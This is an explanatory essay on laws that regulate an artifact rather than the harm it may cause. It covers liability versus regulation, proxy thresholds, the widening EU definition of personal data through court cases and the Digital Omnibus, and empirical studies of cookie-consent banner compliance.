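# Regulating the artifact instead of the harm, from personal data rules to compute thresholds

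## Why laws regulate a thing instead of the harm it may cause

Lawmakers who want to prevent a harm often regulate something else, usually an object or quantity that officials can identify and measure. To reduce deaths in hotel fires, for example, they require hotels to install sprinklers. Privacy laws take this approach when they attach duties to files of information about people, as do recent AI laws that apply to systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. The method is old and often sensible, but the resulting rules can cover harmless cases and miss harmful ones.

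A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a person, product or event under it. A rule can attach to an artifact, such as a record, a computer chip or a trained AI model. Lawmakers often pick a trigger because it is easy to measure and tends to go along with danger. Such a trigger is a proxy, or stand-in, for what they care about.

In EU law, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including a name, an address, or a customer number that somebody could trace back to its owner. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusts while working through many examples, a process called training. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations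 (FLOP).

### Three places to attach a rule

Car laws include rules about the artifact, its use and the harm it causes. An artifact rule applies to anyone who has, makes or moves a thing, whatever they do with it. Registration is an example, since in most countries anyone who keeps a car on public roads must register it, even if they hardly drive it. A speed limit is a use rule, because the duty begins when someone drives. Liability for crashes is a harm rule, because only damage triggers it. Someone who speeds on an empty road and hits nothing may have to pay a fine but not compensation.

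Traffic law needs registration, speed limits and liability together. Registration prevents few crashes on its own, but speed limits and liability would be much harder to enforce if the police couldn't trace a speeding car or one that left the scene of a crash. Speed limits also rely on a proxy. Lawmakers want to prevent crashes, and they regulate speed because a radar gun can measure it, though an alert driver slightly over the limit may be safer than an exhausted one well under it. A rule about conduct can therefore fail in the same way as a rule about objects.

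The economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, similarly divided state intervention by whether it comes before an act, after the act but before any harm, or after harm. With guns, the state can forbid carrying them, punish people who brandish them, or wait until someone gets hurt. Shavell reasoned that if officials cannot tell which carriers will threaten somebody, it may be best to allow carrying and punish brandishing. Yet criminal law does punish people for carrying certain concealed weapons, because the expected harm is large, while a person with a pocket knife will often face no penalty. Most of the difficulty with artifact rules lies in deciding where to draw such lines.

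### When prevention beats liability

If the law waits for harm, nobody has to guess in advance which behaviour is dangerous, since an injury is itself evidence, and the courts deal only with cases in which something went wrong. Shavell thought that penalising every dangerous act, down to each bad turn and each icy pavement, would plausibly produce at least a thousand times as many cases as there are accident suits. The case for acting earlier therefore has to start from some failure in liability. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit, and what administration costs.

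What the state knows can favor either stepping in before harm occurs or relying on liability afterward. If the state has no idea how likely someone is to step on a live wire, it cannot set a sensible penalty for leaving the wire exposed, and it does better to make the owner pay for injuries. But if the state knows that an insecticide is carcinogenic and its users do not, the state may prefer to stop them from using it, because the threat of a lawsuit will not deter people who see no danger. Shavell raised the objection that the state could warn them instead. Where a warning is easy to give and people can act on it, the state's superior knowledge is no reason to step in early.

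Liability for harm may not deter people who can't pay for the damage. Suppose an act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If courts award damages only after harm occurs, liability deters only people with at least 500 to lose, because 10 percent of 500 is 50. A penalty of 100 imposed every time someone does the act deters anyone with at least 50. If the harm is a thousand times larger and a thousand times less likely, the expected harm is still 100 and the penalty works as before, but liability deters only people with at least 500,000. Shavell gave a cinema fire and a nuclear accident as examples of harm that could far exceed the owner's assets.

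Rarity is also an argument for liability, however. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter published by the US National Academy of Engineering in 1994, recommends the tort system (private suits for damages) for very improbable events, because writing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive, and most of that effort would be spent on accidents that never happen. The two arguments conflict when an event is both very rare and very destructive. Which is stronger then depends on whether the possible damage exceeds the assets of whoever might cause it.

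Injurers may also escape suit because nobody can prove they caused the harm. Food poisoning can be hard to trace to a kitchen, and a cancer that appears long after a nuclear leak has many other possible causes. Even a rich injurer has little reason to take care if they expect to escape suit.

These conditions explain why the state might act early, but not why it should attach the rule to a thing. The main reason for that is the cost of administration. An inspector can check for sprinklers in one visit, but checking that hotel staff use a barbecue grill safely would mean watching them almost continuously. Shavell pointed out that fire regulators tend to concentrate on sprinklers and marked exits, where they can judge costs and benefits with some confidence, and to leave alone details such as how much wood a hotel stores in its basement. Devices are easier to judge and check than behaviour,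 which is a good reason for artifact rules. But such rules cover what inspectors can readily assess, and the hazards left out, such as the stored wood, can still cause fires.

For this reason, economists in this tradition seldom recommend a single instrument. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* found that neither method alone reduces risk by the right amount. Regulators know too little about individual parties, so under a uniform standard low-risk firms spend too much on precautions and high-risk firms too little. Liability falls short because some injurers cannot pay and others are never sued. Using both is generally better. The sprinkler rule binds even a restaurant with hardly any assets, and fear of a suit gives a richer one a reason to clear out its oily rags, which inspectors don't check for.

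Shavell called much of the 2003 discussion of particular legal fields "frankly conjectural". The theory mostly gives reasons for existing arrangements and does not measure whether any given rule is worth its cost. The same text ultimately proposes replacing some regulation with fines for harm done and taxes on expected harm, because regulators need more information than anyone can expect them to have. The four conditions are best read as questions to ask about a rule.

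### Bright lines and loose standards

Once lawmakers decide to act early, they have to choose how exact the law should be. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, another economist of law at Harvard, defined this choice by when the law gets its content. Under a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, officials settle the content before people act. Under a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or agency settles it afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because officials have to study and argue over the right number in advance. It is easier to apply because drivers know the limit and the judge needs only the radar reading.

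The better choice then depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The two cost the same at 100 cases. Beyond that the rule is cheaper, by a wide margin for something like traffic, which involves millions of drivers. The standard is much cheaper for conduct that comes up only twice a decade.

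Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be very detailed, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so the errors people often blame on bright lines as such may come from a lack of detail. In Kaplow's example, the simplest speed rule sets the same limit on every road. Lawmakers can refine it by type of road, then by weather, then by vehicle. Each refinement follows the danger more closely but makes the rule harder to write, learn and enforce, and at some point the extra accuracy no longer justifies the added burden. A threshold that consists of one number is easy to write, learn and enforce but follows the danger only crudely.

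### Counting misses and false alarms

An invented example shows how crudely a size threshold picks out dangerous products. A market holds 1,000 products, and 20 of them are dangerous. Nobody can tell which without a costly check, so regulators require a check on every product above a certain size because they expect big products to be dangerous more often. The requirement applies to 100 products, of which 15 are dangerous.

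The other 5 dangerous products are misses, which the trigger leaves out, and the 85 harmless products above the line are false alarms. The proxy works quite well even though 85 of the 100 checks are wasted. A product above the line has a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 2 percent across the whole market and just over half of one percent below the line. If a check costs $10,000 and always finds and fixes the danger, and a dangerous product left alone does $200,000 of damage on average, regulators and firms spend $1 million to prevent $3 million of damage.

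Then manufacturers learn to make small products that do what only large ones could do before. There are still 1,000 products, 20 of them dangerous, and the threshold still covers 100, but only 4 of those 100 are now dangerous.

| | At first | After the danger moves |
|---|---|---|
| Products above the line | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous products caught | 15 | 4 |
| False alarms | 85 | 96 |
| Misses | 5 | 16 |
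| Cost of the checks | $1 million | $1 million |
| Damage prevented | $3 million | $0.8 million |

The rule now costs more than it saves, though every firm complies and the agency carries out as many checks as before. Lowering the threshold may not help. If a lower threshold covered 500 products, 16 of them dangerous, the checks would cost $5 million and prevent $3.2 million of damage. Size is no longer a good guide to which products are dangerous, so regulators need a different measure.

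Regulators may also be slow to notice when a threshold misses harmful products. The owner of a harmless product above the threshold pays for an unnecessary check and can complain about it, but nobody checks products below the threshold, so a harmful one is discovered only when it does damage.

### Five ways a proxy fails

For a given proxy, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Three other failures have little to do with where the threshold is set.

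A firm can avoid a threshold by shrinking its product to just under the limit or selling it in two halves, and the danger stays the same. *Risk Regulation, Management*, a report for the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol in England, uses the phrase "creative compliance" for strategies that sidestep the rules and defeat their purpose. A threshold can also become outdated, with a similar result, without anyone trying to avoid it. In the example above, the manufacturers may never have thought about the threshold; they just got better at making small products while the number in the law stayed the same.

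The last problem is paperwork that displaces the aim. A hotel may keep a perfect file of fire certificates while a closed valve cuts off the water to its sprinklers, and an inspector who checks only the file will record a success. The trigger may have picked out the right hotel, but the duty that follows has become record-keeping rather than fire safety. Avoidance, ageing and paperwork all tend to get worse with time, and they produce drift, the growing distance between what a rule does and what lawmakers meant it to do.

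### Opening an inquiry or deciding the outcome

How much a bad proxy matters depends on what happens to the things it catches. Some triggers are screens, which only open an inquiry. In many places a restaurant must pass a safety inspection before it can open, so being a restaurant triggers the inspection, but the state of the kitchen decides the result. Other triggers are verdicts, which decide the outcome themselves. A tollgate that turns oversize vehicles away from a tunnel is a verdict. It is a good one because the proxy is nearly the same as the harm, since a lorry taller than the tunnel will hit the roof whoever drives it.

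The costs of a ban and a screen differ much more in the market of 1,000 products. Suppose a harmless product is worth $100,000 to its users. Banning everything above the size limit would block 85 harmless products, destroying $8.5 million of value to prevent $3 million of damage. Using the same limit as a screen costs $1 million. A proxy far too rough to justify a ban can still make a decent screen, provided the inquiry that follows can tell dangerous products from harmless ones. If inspectors cannot do this, or there are too few of them, firms file a form and wait, or keep their products small to avoid the delay, and the screen works much like a ban.

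The screen leaves the 5 dangerous products below the line unchecked, so it matters whether the law also treats them as safe. In American accident law, as Shavell noted, compliance with a safety regulation is not a general defence, so a firm that met every requirement can still have to pay damages when its product hurts someone. If lawmakers changed that and gave everything below the line immunity from suit, the law would treat small products as safe without checking them, and no rule would cover the 5 dangerous ones.

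## Personal data as the trigger of privacy law, and how the category grew

Around 1970 the government of Hesse, a West German state, set out to computerise its whole administration within ten years. Its planners warned that the project could lead to a kind of rule by technocrats. Critics feared that it would threaten people's privacy, and that the state parliament would struggle to check ministries that had all the data and the machines to analyse it. On 30 September 1970 the parliament passed the world's first data protection act.

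The act covered all data that public authorities processed by machine, whether or not the data were about people. It also created a commissioner, whose tasks included monitoring whether computers shifted power between branches of government. The commissioner's first report, LfD Hessen (1972), has sections on leaving out identifying details and on storing them separately, two techniques still disputed in court in 2025.

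Records about individuals soon became the main concern. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practice for automated records. Under the code, organisations could not keep secret systems of records on people. People could find out what a record about them contained, correct it, and stop an organisation from using it for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations had to make sure their records were reliable and guard against misuse.

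In its 1983 ruling on a planned census, the German Federal Constitutional Court derived from the constitution a right to informational self-determination, meaning that people may in principle decide who learns and uses their personal data. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may stay away from a meeting or a protest, which damages democracy as well as the individual. They also thought that no data is trivial under automated processing, because a harmless detail can gain meaning once a computer links it to others.

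The EU's Data Protection Directive followed in 1995. Its aims were to protect people's fundamental rights, particularly privacy, and to let personal data move freely between member states. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in May 2018, has the same aims.

### Rights, power and harm

This history suggests an objection to treating personal data as a proxy for harm. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, contains a right to the protection of personal data (Article 8) that is separate from the right to private life (Article 7). Article 8 requires fair processing for specified purposes, with the person's consent or some other basis in law. It also gives people the right to access and correct their data, and requires an independent authority to check compliance. Article 8 doesn't mention harm, so on this view a company that keeps a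 secret file on someone has wronged them even if nobody ever opens the file. The paper *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* defends a version of this position. It argues that data protection is a way of governing the flow of data fairly and accountably, and that confusing it with privacy makes it less able to deal with collective harms.

The objection is right about the aims, and it changes what counts as a false alarm. If a patient asks a hospital for their file and finds nothing wrong in it, the duty to show the file has still served its purpose. But the trigger can also fit a rights-based aim badly. An organisation may have power over people through information that isn't about them, and the law may impose heavy duties on the keeper of a file that gives it no power over anyone.

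Scholars also disagree about what the right protects. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova's *The law of everything* (2018) points out that the GDPR refers to people's fundamental rights and freedoms but does little to clarify which objectives it pursues. Nolan's thesis on Article 8 found the individual's role in the GDPR to be at times contradictory. Judging whether data protection law works therefore requires choosing an aim to measure it against, and the history gives some support to both preventing harm to people and limiting power over them.

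### When information counts as personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data in EU law as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national regulators that advised on the Directive, published an opinion on what each part of the phrase means. The opinion did not bind the courts, but it shaped how organisations applied the law.

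The Working Party read "any information" to include facts and opinions, whether true or false, in any format. A child's drawing of the family can contain personal data about both the child and the parents. It read "relating to" almost as widely. Information can relate to a person through its content, as a medical file does; through its purpose, if someone uses it to assess or influence the person; or through its result, if using it is likely to affect the person's interests. Any one of these links is enough, and the effect needn't be large.

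Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory text that precedes the GDPR's articles, a person is "identifiable" if the controller or another person could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Objective factors such as cost, time and available technology determine what is reasonably likely, and a purely hypothetical chance of identification doesn't count. A file that was anonymous when a company collected it may therefore become personal data years later, even if nobody has changed it, because computers have improved or somebody has published another database to compare it with.

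Recital 26 also separates anonymous data, which fall outside the law, from pseudonymised data. An organisation pseudonymises a file by replacing names with codes and keeping the key to the codes elsewhere. Purtova described a common conversation in which data scientists assume that removing the names frees them from the law, and data protection lawyers reply that anyone who can get the key still has personal data.

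Some cases are hard to decide even with the test. Advertisers have put up billboards with cameras that estimate the age, sex and mood of whoever is standing in front and pick an advert to match. The billboards don't recognise the same face later. In 2017 the Irish data protection commissioner took the view that the technology does not record or store personally identifiable data. Purtova thought that showing someone an advert chosen for them singles them out, and so identifies them under the GDPR.

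Once information counts as personal data, the law requires neither a ban nor an inspection. The controller gets a long list of duties to carry out on its own:

- before it starts, it must settle its purpose, find a legal ground such as consent or a contract, and tell people what it is doing;
- while it holds the data, it must keep them accurate and secure, and delete them when it no longer needs them;
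- if people ask, it must show them their data, correct errors and in some cases stop or erase;
- at all times it must be able to prove that it complies, and for risky projects it must assess the likely impact in writing.

Serious breaches of the GDPR can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR scales a few duties to risk, but none of its duties apply to information that isn't personal data, so a great deal depends on how the law defines personal data.

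### IP addresses and exam scripts

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing each visitor's IP address, the number that an internet provider assigns to a connection. The addresses changed from one session to the next, so the website operator couldn't tell who was behind one, but the provider could. In 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided that the addresses could be personal data for the operator if it had legal means to get the missing information from the provider, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. The court has since repeated that one person need not hold all the information that identifies somebody. But under the same line of cases, a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

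A year after *Breyer* widened the idea of who is identifiable, *Nowak* widened the idea of what information relates to a person. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked the professional body for his script. The body refused because it did not regard the script as personal data. The Court of Justice held that it was, because the answers reflect the candidate's knowledge and way of thinking, the examiners use them to judge his ability, and the result can affect his career. It held that the examiner's comments are also personal data, about both the candidate and the examiner.

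The court had taken a narrower view in 2014, when it decided that a legal analysis in a Dutch residence permit applicant's file was not itself personal data, partly because the right of access existed to protect privacy, not to provide access to administrative documents. Purtova read *Nowak* as effectively overruling that approach.

The reasoning in *Nowak* matters more than its result for exam scripts. The professional body could point to awkward consequences of treating the scripts as personal data, since a right to correct one's data sounds odd when the data are wrong answers. The court replied that the right would not let candidates fix their mistakes, but would help if two scripts had been mixed up. It also held that whether something is personal data cannot depend on the consequences of calling it that, so the law's scope does not shrink when its duties become hard to carry out.

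### Weather as personal data

Purtova took this logic to its conclusion with an example she called provocative. Stratumseind is a nightlife street in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, where the city and several companies installed sensors to predict and calm trouble. The sensors track phones over Wi-Fi, count visitors and record sound, and a weather station measures rainfall, temperature and wind. All the data goes into one database.

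Under the Working Party's definition, rainfall readings on Stratumseind are personal data. They are information, and they relate to the visitors because the database exists to assess and influence how visitors behave, for instance by changing the street lighting. Video and phone signals make the visitors identifiable. The same readings from a remote weather station probably wouldn't be personal data. But Purtova expected cities and homes to become more like Stratumseind until nearly all data could be used to assess or influence somebody, which would make data protection "the law of everything".

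She did not want a narrower definition, at least for now. She thought data that can affect people should carry some protection, and in practice companies recognised far less data as personal than the law did. She worried instead about the duties. A prohibition on theft can bind everyone all the time because obeying it takes no work, whereas the GDPR requires constant activity from nearly anyone who handles nearly any information. She predicted that organisations would buy certificates and fill in checklists for appearance's sake, and that regulators would enforce selectively because they could not enforce everywhere.

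Purtova saw three possible solutions. Lawmakers could narrow the definition of personal data, but that would exclude people who need protection, and a company without the tools to identify people can often rent those tools. They could match the duties to the risk, but somebody would have to decide where each level of risk starts. Or they could abandon the category and require everyone who processes information automatically to assess its likely effect on people, which she thought deserved careful consideration. This last option would restore something close to the trigger of the 1970 Hesse act, which applied to machine processing regardless of what the data were about.

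A reply, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023), argues that the concept is broad but not limitless. The disagreement is largely over the word "likely". Plenty of data fall outside the concept if regulators require a realistic chance of identification and a real link to a person, but very little does if they include whatever an unpredictable algorithm might one day do with a reading. Purtova has since become more sceptical of targeting data at all. In *Against Data Fixation*, Purtova and Newell (2025) argue that lawmakers who frame a digital problem as a data problem often miss the causes they want to control, and may neglect to modernise older fields of law.

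### The same file in different hands

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on whether data remains personal when it passes to someone who cannot tell whom it is about. The case concerned a failed bank, Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken over its winding-up in 2017. Former shareholders and creditors registered with proof of identity and then commented on whether they should get compensation. The Board gave each comment a code and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the procedure.

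Deloitte received the codes but not the registration data. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, the Board had filtered and grouped the comments, and Deloitte did not know whether one person or several had made a given point. Some commenters complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would see their views. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, agreed. A lower EU court annulled its decision, and the EDPS appealed.

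The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment but accepted only part of the EDPS's case, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The comments related to the people who wrote them, because an opinion is always closely linked to the person who holds it. The Board could identify those people, so it should have told them about Deloitte when it collected the comments. But the judges rejected the EDPS's claim that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone. For Deloitte, the comments might not be personal data.

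The Court of Justice of the EU held that the comments could be treated as not personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could not undo the pseudonymisation or identify people in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other data. If Deloitte passed the comments to someone who could identify the people who wrote them, the comments would be personal data for the purposes of that transfer. The judges pointed out that an organisation can hardly inform people it cannot identify.

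This is a sensible result for Deloitte, but it changes how personal data works as a trigger. Under the broader reading, an inspector could look at a file and ask whether anyone could link it to a person. Now the inspector also has to know who holds the file, what else they hold, what their contracts forbid and who will receive the data next. This makes the rule somewhat harder to check, and ease of checking is what makes artifact rules attractive to officials.

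### The attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would write a relative test into Article 4(1). Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The rule on recipients went further than the court, which had held that the recipient's abilities count when an organisation hands data over.

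Governments resisted the new definition, and a compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, circulated in February dropped it. D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, Poland and Sweden, objected that this undermined one of the main simplifications in the package. France, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), preferred to keep the existing definition as the court now interprets it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but was open to addressing the problem another way. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a critical commentary, said that a later draft had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including the definition.

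The Council of the EU announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the Commission's change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". During the talks, a Council paper suggested moving part of the Recital 26 test into the articles and asking the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

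Negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission cannot begin until the Parliament has agreed its own position. In December 2026 the original definition therefore still applies as the court interprets it, so the relative test is already law. The remaining dispute is over how far the test goes, and whether lawmakers should decide that or leave it to regulators and courts.

### Sensitive data and the shopping basket

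The category of sensitive data has widened in the same way. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent, medical care and data that people have plainly made public themselves. Solove (2023) observes in *Data Is What Data Does* that privacy laws around the world have copied the idea, but argues that lawmakers should regulate use, harm and risk instead.

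Case C-184/20, which the Court of Justice decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Names aren't on Article 9's list of sensitive data, but a reader who compares the partner's name with the declarant's can usually work out the declarant's sexual orientation, whether the partner is of the same or the opposite sex. The court held that data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction, get the same protection as data that state it.

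To see how far this could go, suppose a grocery shop has 10,000 customers with loyalty cards, of whom 200 are pregnant. Its analysts notice that 60 percent of pregnant customers start buying both unscented lotion and mineral supplements, compared with 3 percent of the others. Among the customers who do this, 80 percent of the pregnant ones also stop buying wine, compared with 10 percent of the rest.

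| Customers | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Share pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All card holders | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Buy lotion and supplements | 120 | 294 | 29% |
| Also stop buying wine | 96 | 29 | 77% |

The purchases are personal data because the card links them to a name. If the shop assigns its customers a pregnancy score, the score is health data, even though it is wrong for 29 of the 125 people in the last row. An insurer or employer who acted on the score could hurt those 29 people too.

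A list of purchases is harder to classify when nobody has calculated anything from it yet. Buying lotion is not a medical fact, but the list is enough to deduce one. In 2024 the Court of Justice decided that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the buyer is only probably the patient, though it did not say how probable this must be. In a 2023 case about Meta, it had held that when an operator collects a set of data as a block, the whole set falls under the prohibition if it contains even one sensitive item that cannot be separated from the rest.

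If the raw list counts as sensitive, the shop needs explicit consent or another exception for its whole loyalty scheme, and so does nearly every other retailer. If only the score counts, the duty starts when someone analyses the list, and Article 9 in practice regulates how data is used. The rulings lean towards the wider reading. A regulator who applied that reading literally would find sensitive data in most customer databases and would have to choose which cases to pursue.

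### Outside the category

The definition kept growing but still missed some data that could be traced to individuals. Organisations have often released data as anonymous and later learned that outsiders could put names back, and Purtova collected several such cases. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney calculated that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. Philippe Golle later repeated the calculation with newer census data and got 63 percent. In 2008 two researchers showed how to match records from a file of 500,000 Netflix subscribers' film ratings with public reviews on another website. A study of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops found that 90 percent of them could be picked out by where they had paid on four occasions.

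Defenders of de-identification answer that it works when experts do it properly, and that the famous failures involved files with many details about each person. Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers in the Netflix case, and Edward Felten replied that most useful datasets now contain that much detail. If somebody can realistically re-identify the people in a file, the file was legally personal data all along, but its owner has treated it as exempt. Nobody asked for consent, wrote an impact assessment or limited who could copy it, and the mistake comes to light only when an outsider tests the file.

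Even a perfect definition of personal data would miss other harms, because they fall on people about whom no one holds data. The legal scholar Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argued that data about some people are valuable largely for what they reveal about others. Bits & Bäume's *What Your Data Discloses About Others* (2023) applies the argument to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and reports that data shared by a quarter of a million people enabled it to target 800 times as many. Facebook's estimate of 87 million people affected gives a ratio nearer 350. The example is weaker than it looks, because the app that gathered the data also collected information about users' friends. The problem for those friends was that one user's consent was treated as covering another, not that their data was missing.

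Suppose a bank studies the loans of 10,000 customers, with their consent, and finds that borrowers in one district repay less often. If it then rejects an applicant because they live there, it has used the applicant's address, so the GDPR applies to that decision. If it instead closes its branch there and stops advertising, residents on whom it has never held a record also lose a nearby lender, but they have no file to see or correct and no consent to withdraw.

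## What data protection duties did in practice

Most people in Europe encounter data protection law through banners that ask about cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. Researchers have studied the duty to obtain consent more than any other. They have also interviewed privacy officers and followed apps, advertisers and cloud customers before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Far fewer have measured fraud and identity theft. The evidence is therefore fairly strong on whether organisations complied but thin on whether people suffered less harm.

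### How the design of the box decides the answer

The cookie rule comes from another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive. Since a 2009 amendment, a website may store or read information on a visitor's device only if the visitor agrees first, unless the service the visitor asked for needs it, as a shopping basket does. This applies whether or not the information is personal data. The GDPR supplies the standard for consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, point out that websites already needed consent for tracking before 2018, and attribute that year's rush of new consent boxes mostly to fear of the GDPR's fines.

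In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested how much the design of a consent box affects visitors' answers. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they showed different boxes to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. The first experiment varied the box's position, the second the choices it offered and the third its wording. When the box was in the bottom left corner, 37 percent of visitors reacted to it, compared with 3 percent when it was a bar across the top.

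Ticking the options in advance made the largest difference. Some visitors to the shopping site saw a list of cookie categories with nothing ticked, and 2 of the 1,239 who answered accepted every category. Others saw the same list with everything already ticked, and 84 percent of the 1,380 who answered accepted it all. Most visitors ignored the box and are not counted in these figures. Cookiebot, a company that sells ready-made consent boxes, gave the researchers about 3 million records from 2,000 other websites. On those sites, 6 percent accepted every category when nothing was ticked, and 99 percent did when everything was.

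The software assigned the consent notices in turn, so the visitors in the two groups presumably had much the same views on privacy. The website's owner therefore largely decides the visitors' answer by choosing the notice's design, which is why the GDPR rules out boxes ticked in advance. Few visitors answered the follow-up survey. Of the 94 who said what they thought would happen if they declined, 28 expected to lose access to the site and 12 expected the site to carry on as if they had accepted.

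For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues ran a program over the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019 and collected 680 consent boxes supplied by the five most common consent platforms. They checked the boxes against three minimum conditions: the visitor had to do something definite to agree, rejecting everything could take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional item could come ticked. Only 80 of the 680, or 11.8 percent, met all three.

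About a third of the sites treated something other than a clear choice as consent, and 17 percent counted merely visiting the page as consent. Among sites that listed the outside companies receiving data, the median list had 315 names. Reading the descriptions would take about half an hour per site. The three conditions are only the ones a program can check, so the share of fully lawful consent boxes must have been even lower.

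The same team then asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that added consent boxes to pages they visited. Taking the reject button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and some came through an author's personal network, so the exact figure may not carry over to other people. The effect was in the same direction as in the German experiment. Of the 1,280 answers, 17 chose particular purposes or companies, although consent is supposed to be that specific under the law.

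### Fines and reject buttons

In a much larger audit in 2025, Nouwens and colleagues examined 254,148 websites in 31 countries. Two thirds had a consent box, and 15 percent of the boxes met a similar set of minimum conditions. The usual reason for failing was a missing reject button. On the first screen, 88 percent of boxes offered a way to accept and 45 percent a way to reject. Compliance ranged from 3 percent of boxes in Slovenia to 28 percent in Spain. The researchers found little evidence that regulators' fines or guidance had made a difference.

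Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful view in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. Toubiana works for the French regulator. The team replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries and looked at the 2,479 that had a consent box throughout. The share of these offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 3 percent in September 2018 to 31 percent in September 2024. Reject buttons tended to be more common in countries whose regulators had brought more cookie cases. They also tended to be more common where regulators had published guidance, and this link was clearer.

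A correlation across 23 countries could easily reflect something else, such as a public that cares more about privacy. Slovakia has no recorded cookie cases or guidance, yet 43 percent of its consent boxes had a reject option in 2024. The French timeline is better evidence. At the end of December 2021, the French regulator penalised Google and Meta for not putting a reject button beside the accept button. The number of French sites with a reject option rose about 16 percent by March 2022 and about another 22 percent by September. Dimova and colleagues saw no such jump after the regulator published a recommendation in 2020, or when its grace period ended in 2021.

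The two studies can both be right. The 2025 audit compared countries at one moment and applied stricter conditions, while the archive study followed the same sites over six years and counted any reject option, even one on a later screen. The archive study also missed about half of the boxes that a person could find by hand, so its trend is more reliable than its levels. Together, the studies suggest that large fines for a specific, visible fault lead many websites to fix it, but that most boxes still break the law in some way.

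Researchers also disagree about the consent platforms. In the 2025 audit, the choice of platform accounted for 18 percent of the variation in compliance, so Nouwens and colleagues recommended studying how much control the platforms have and where pressure on them would work. Three companies supply 37 percent of the consent boxes that come from platforms, so a regulator could reach many websites through them. Dimova and colleagues want regulators to oversee the platforms, but found that the platforms had done little to improve compliance so far. Sites with and without a platform improved at about the same time, probably because their owners had heard about the same cases.

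Rejecting cookies seems to prevent most of the tracking that accepting would allow, but many websites probably still collect data from people who reject. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, checked 97,000 websites popular in the EU and estimated that 65 percent of those offering rejection probably do this. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) found that 602 sites set an average of 12.7 cookies before the visitor did anything, 12.8 after rejection and 50.6 after acceptance. Marketing cookies made up 13 percent of the total after rejection and 34 percent after acceptance, or fewer than 2 per site compared with about 17. About half of all the cookies had no known purpose, so the true difference could be smaller.

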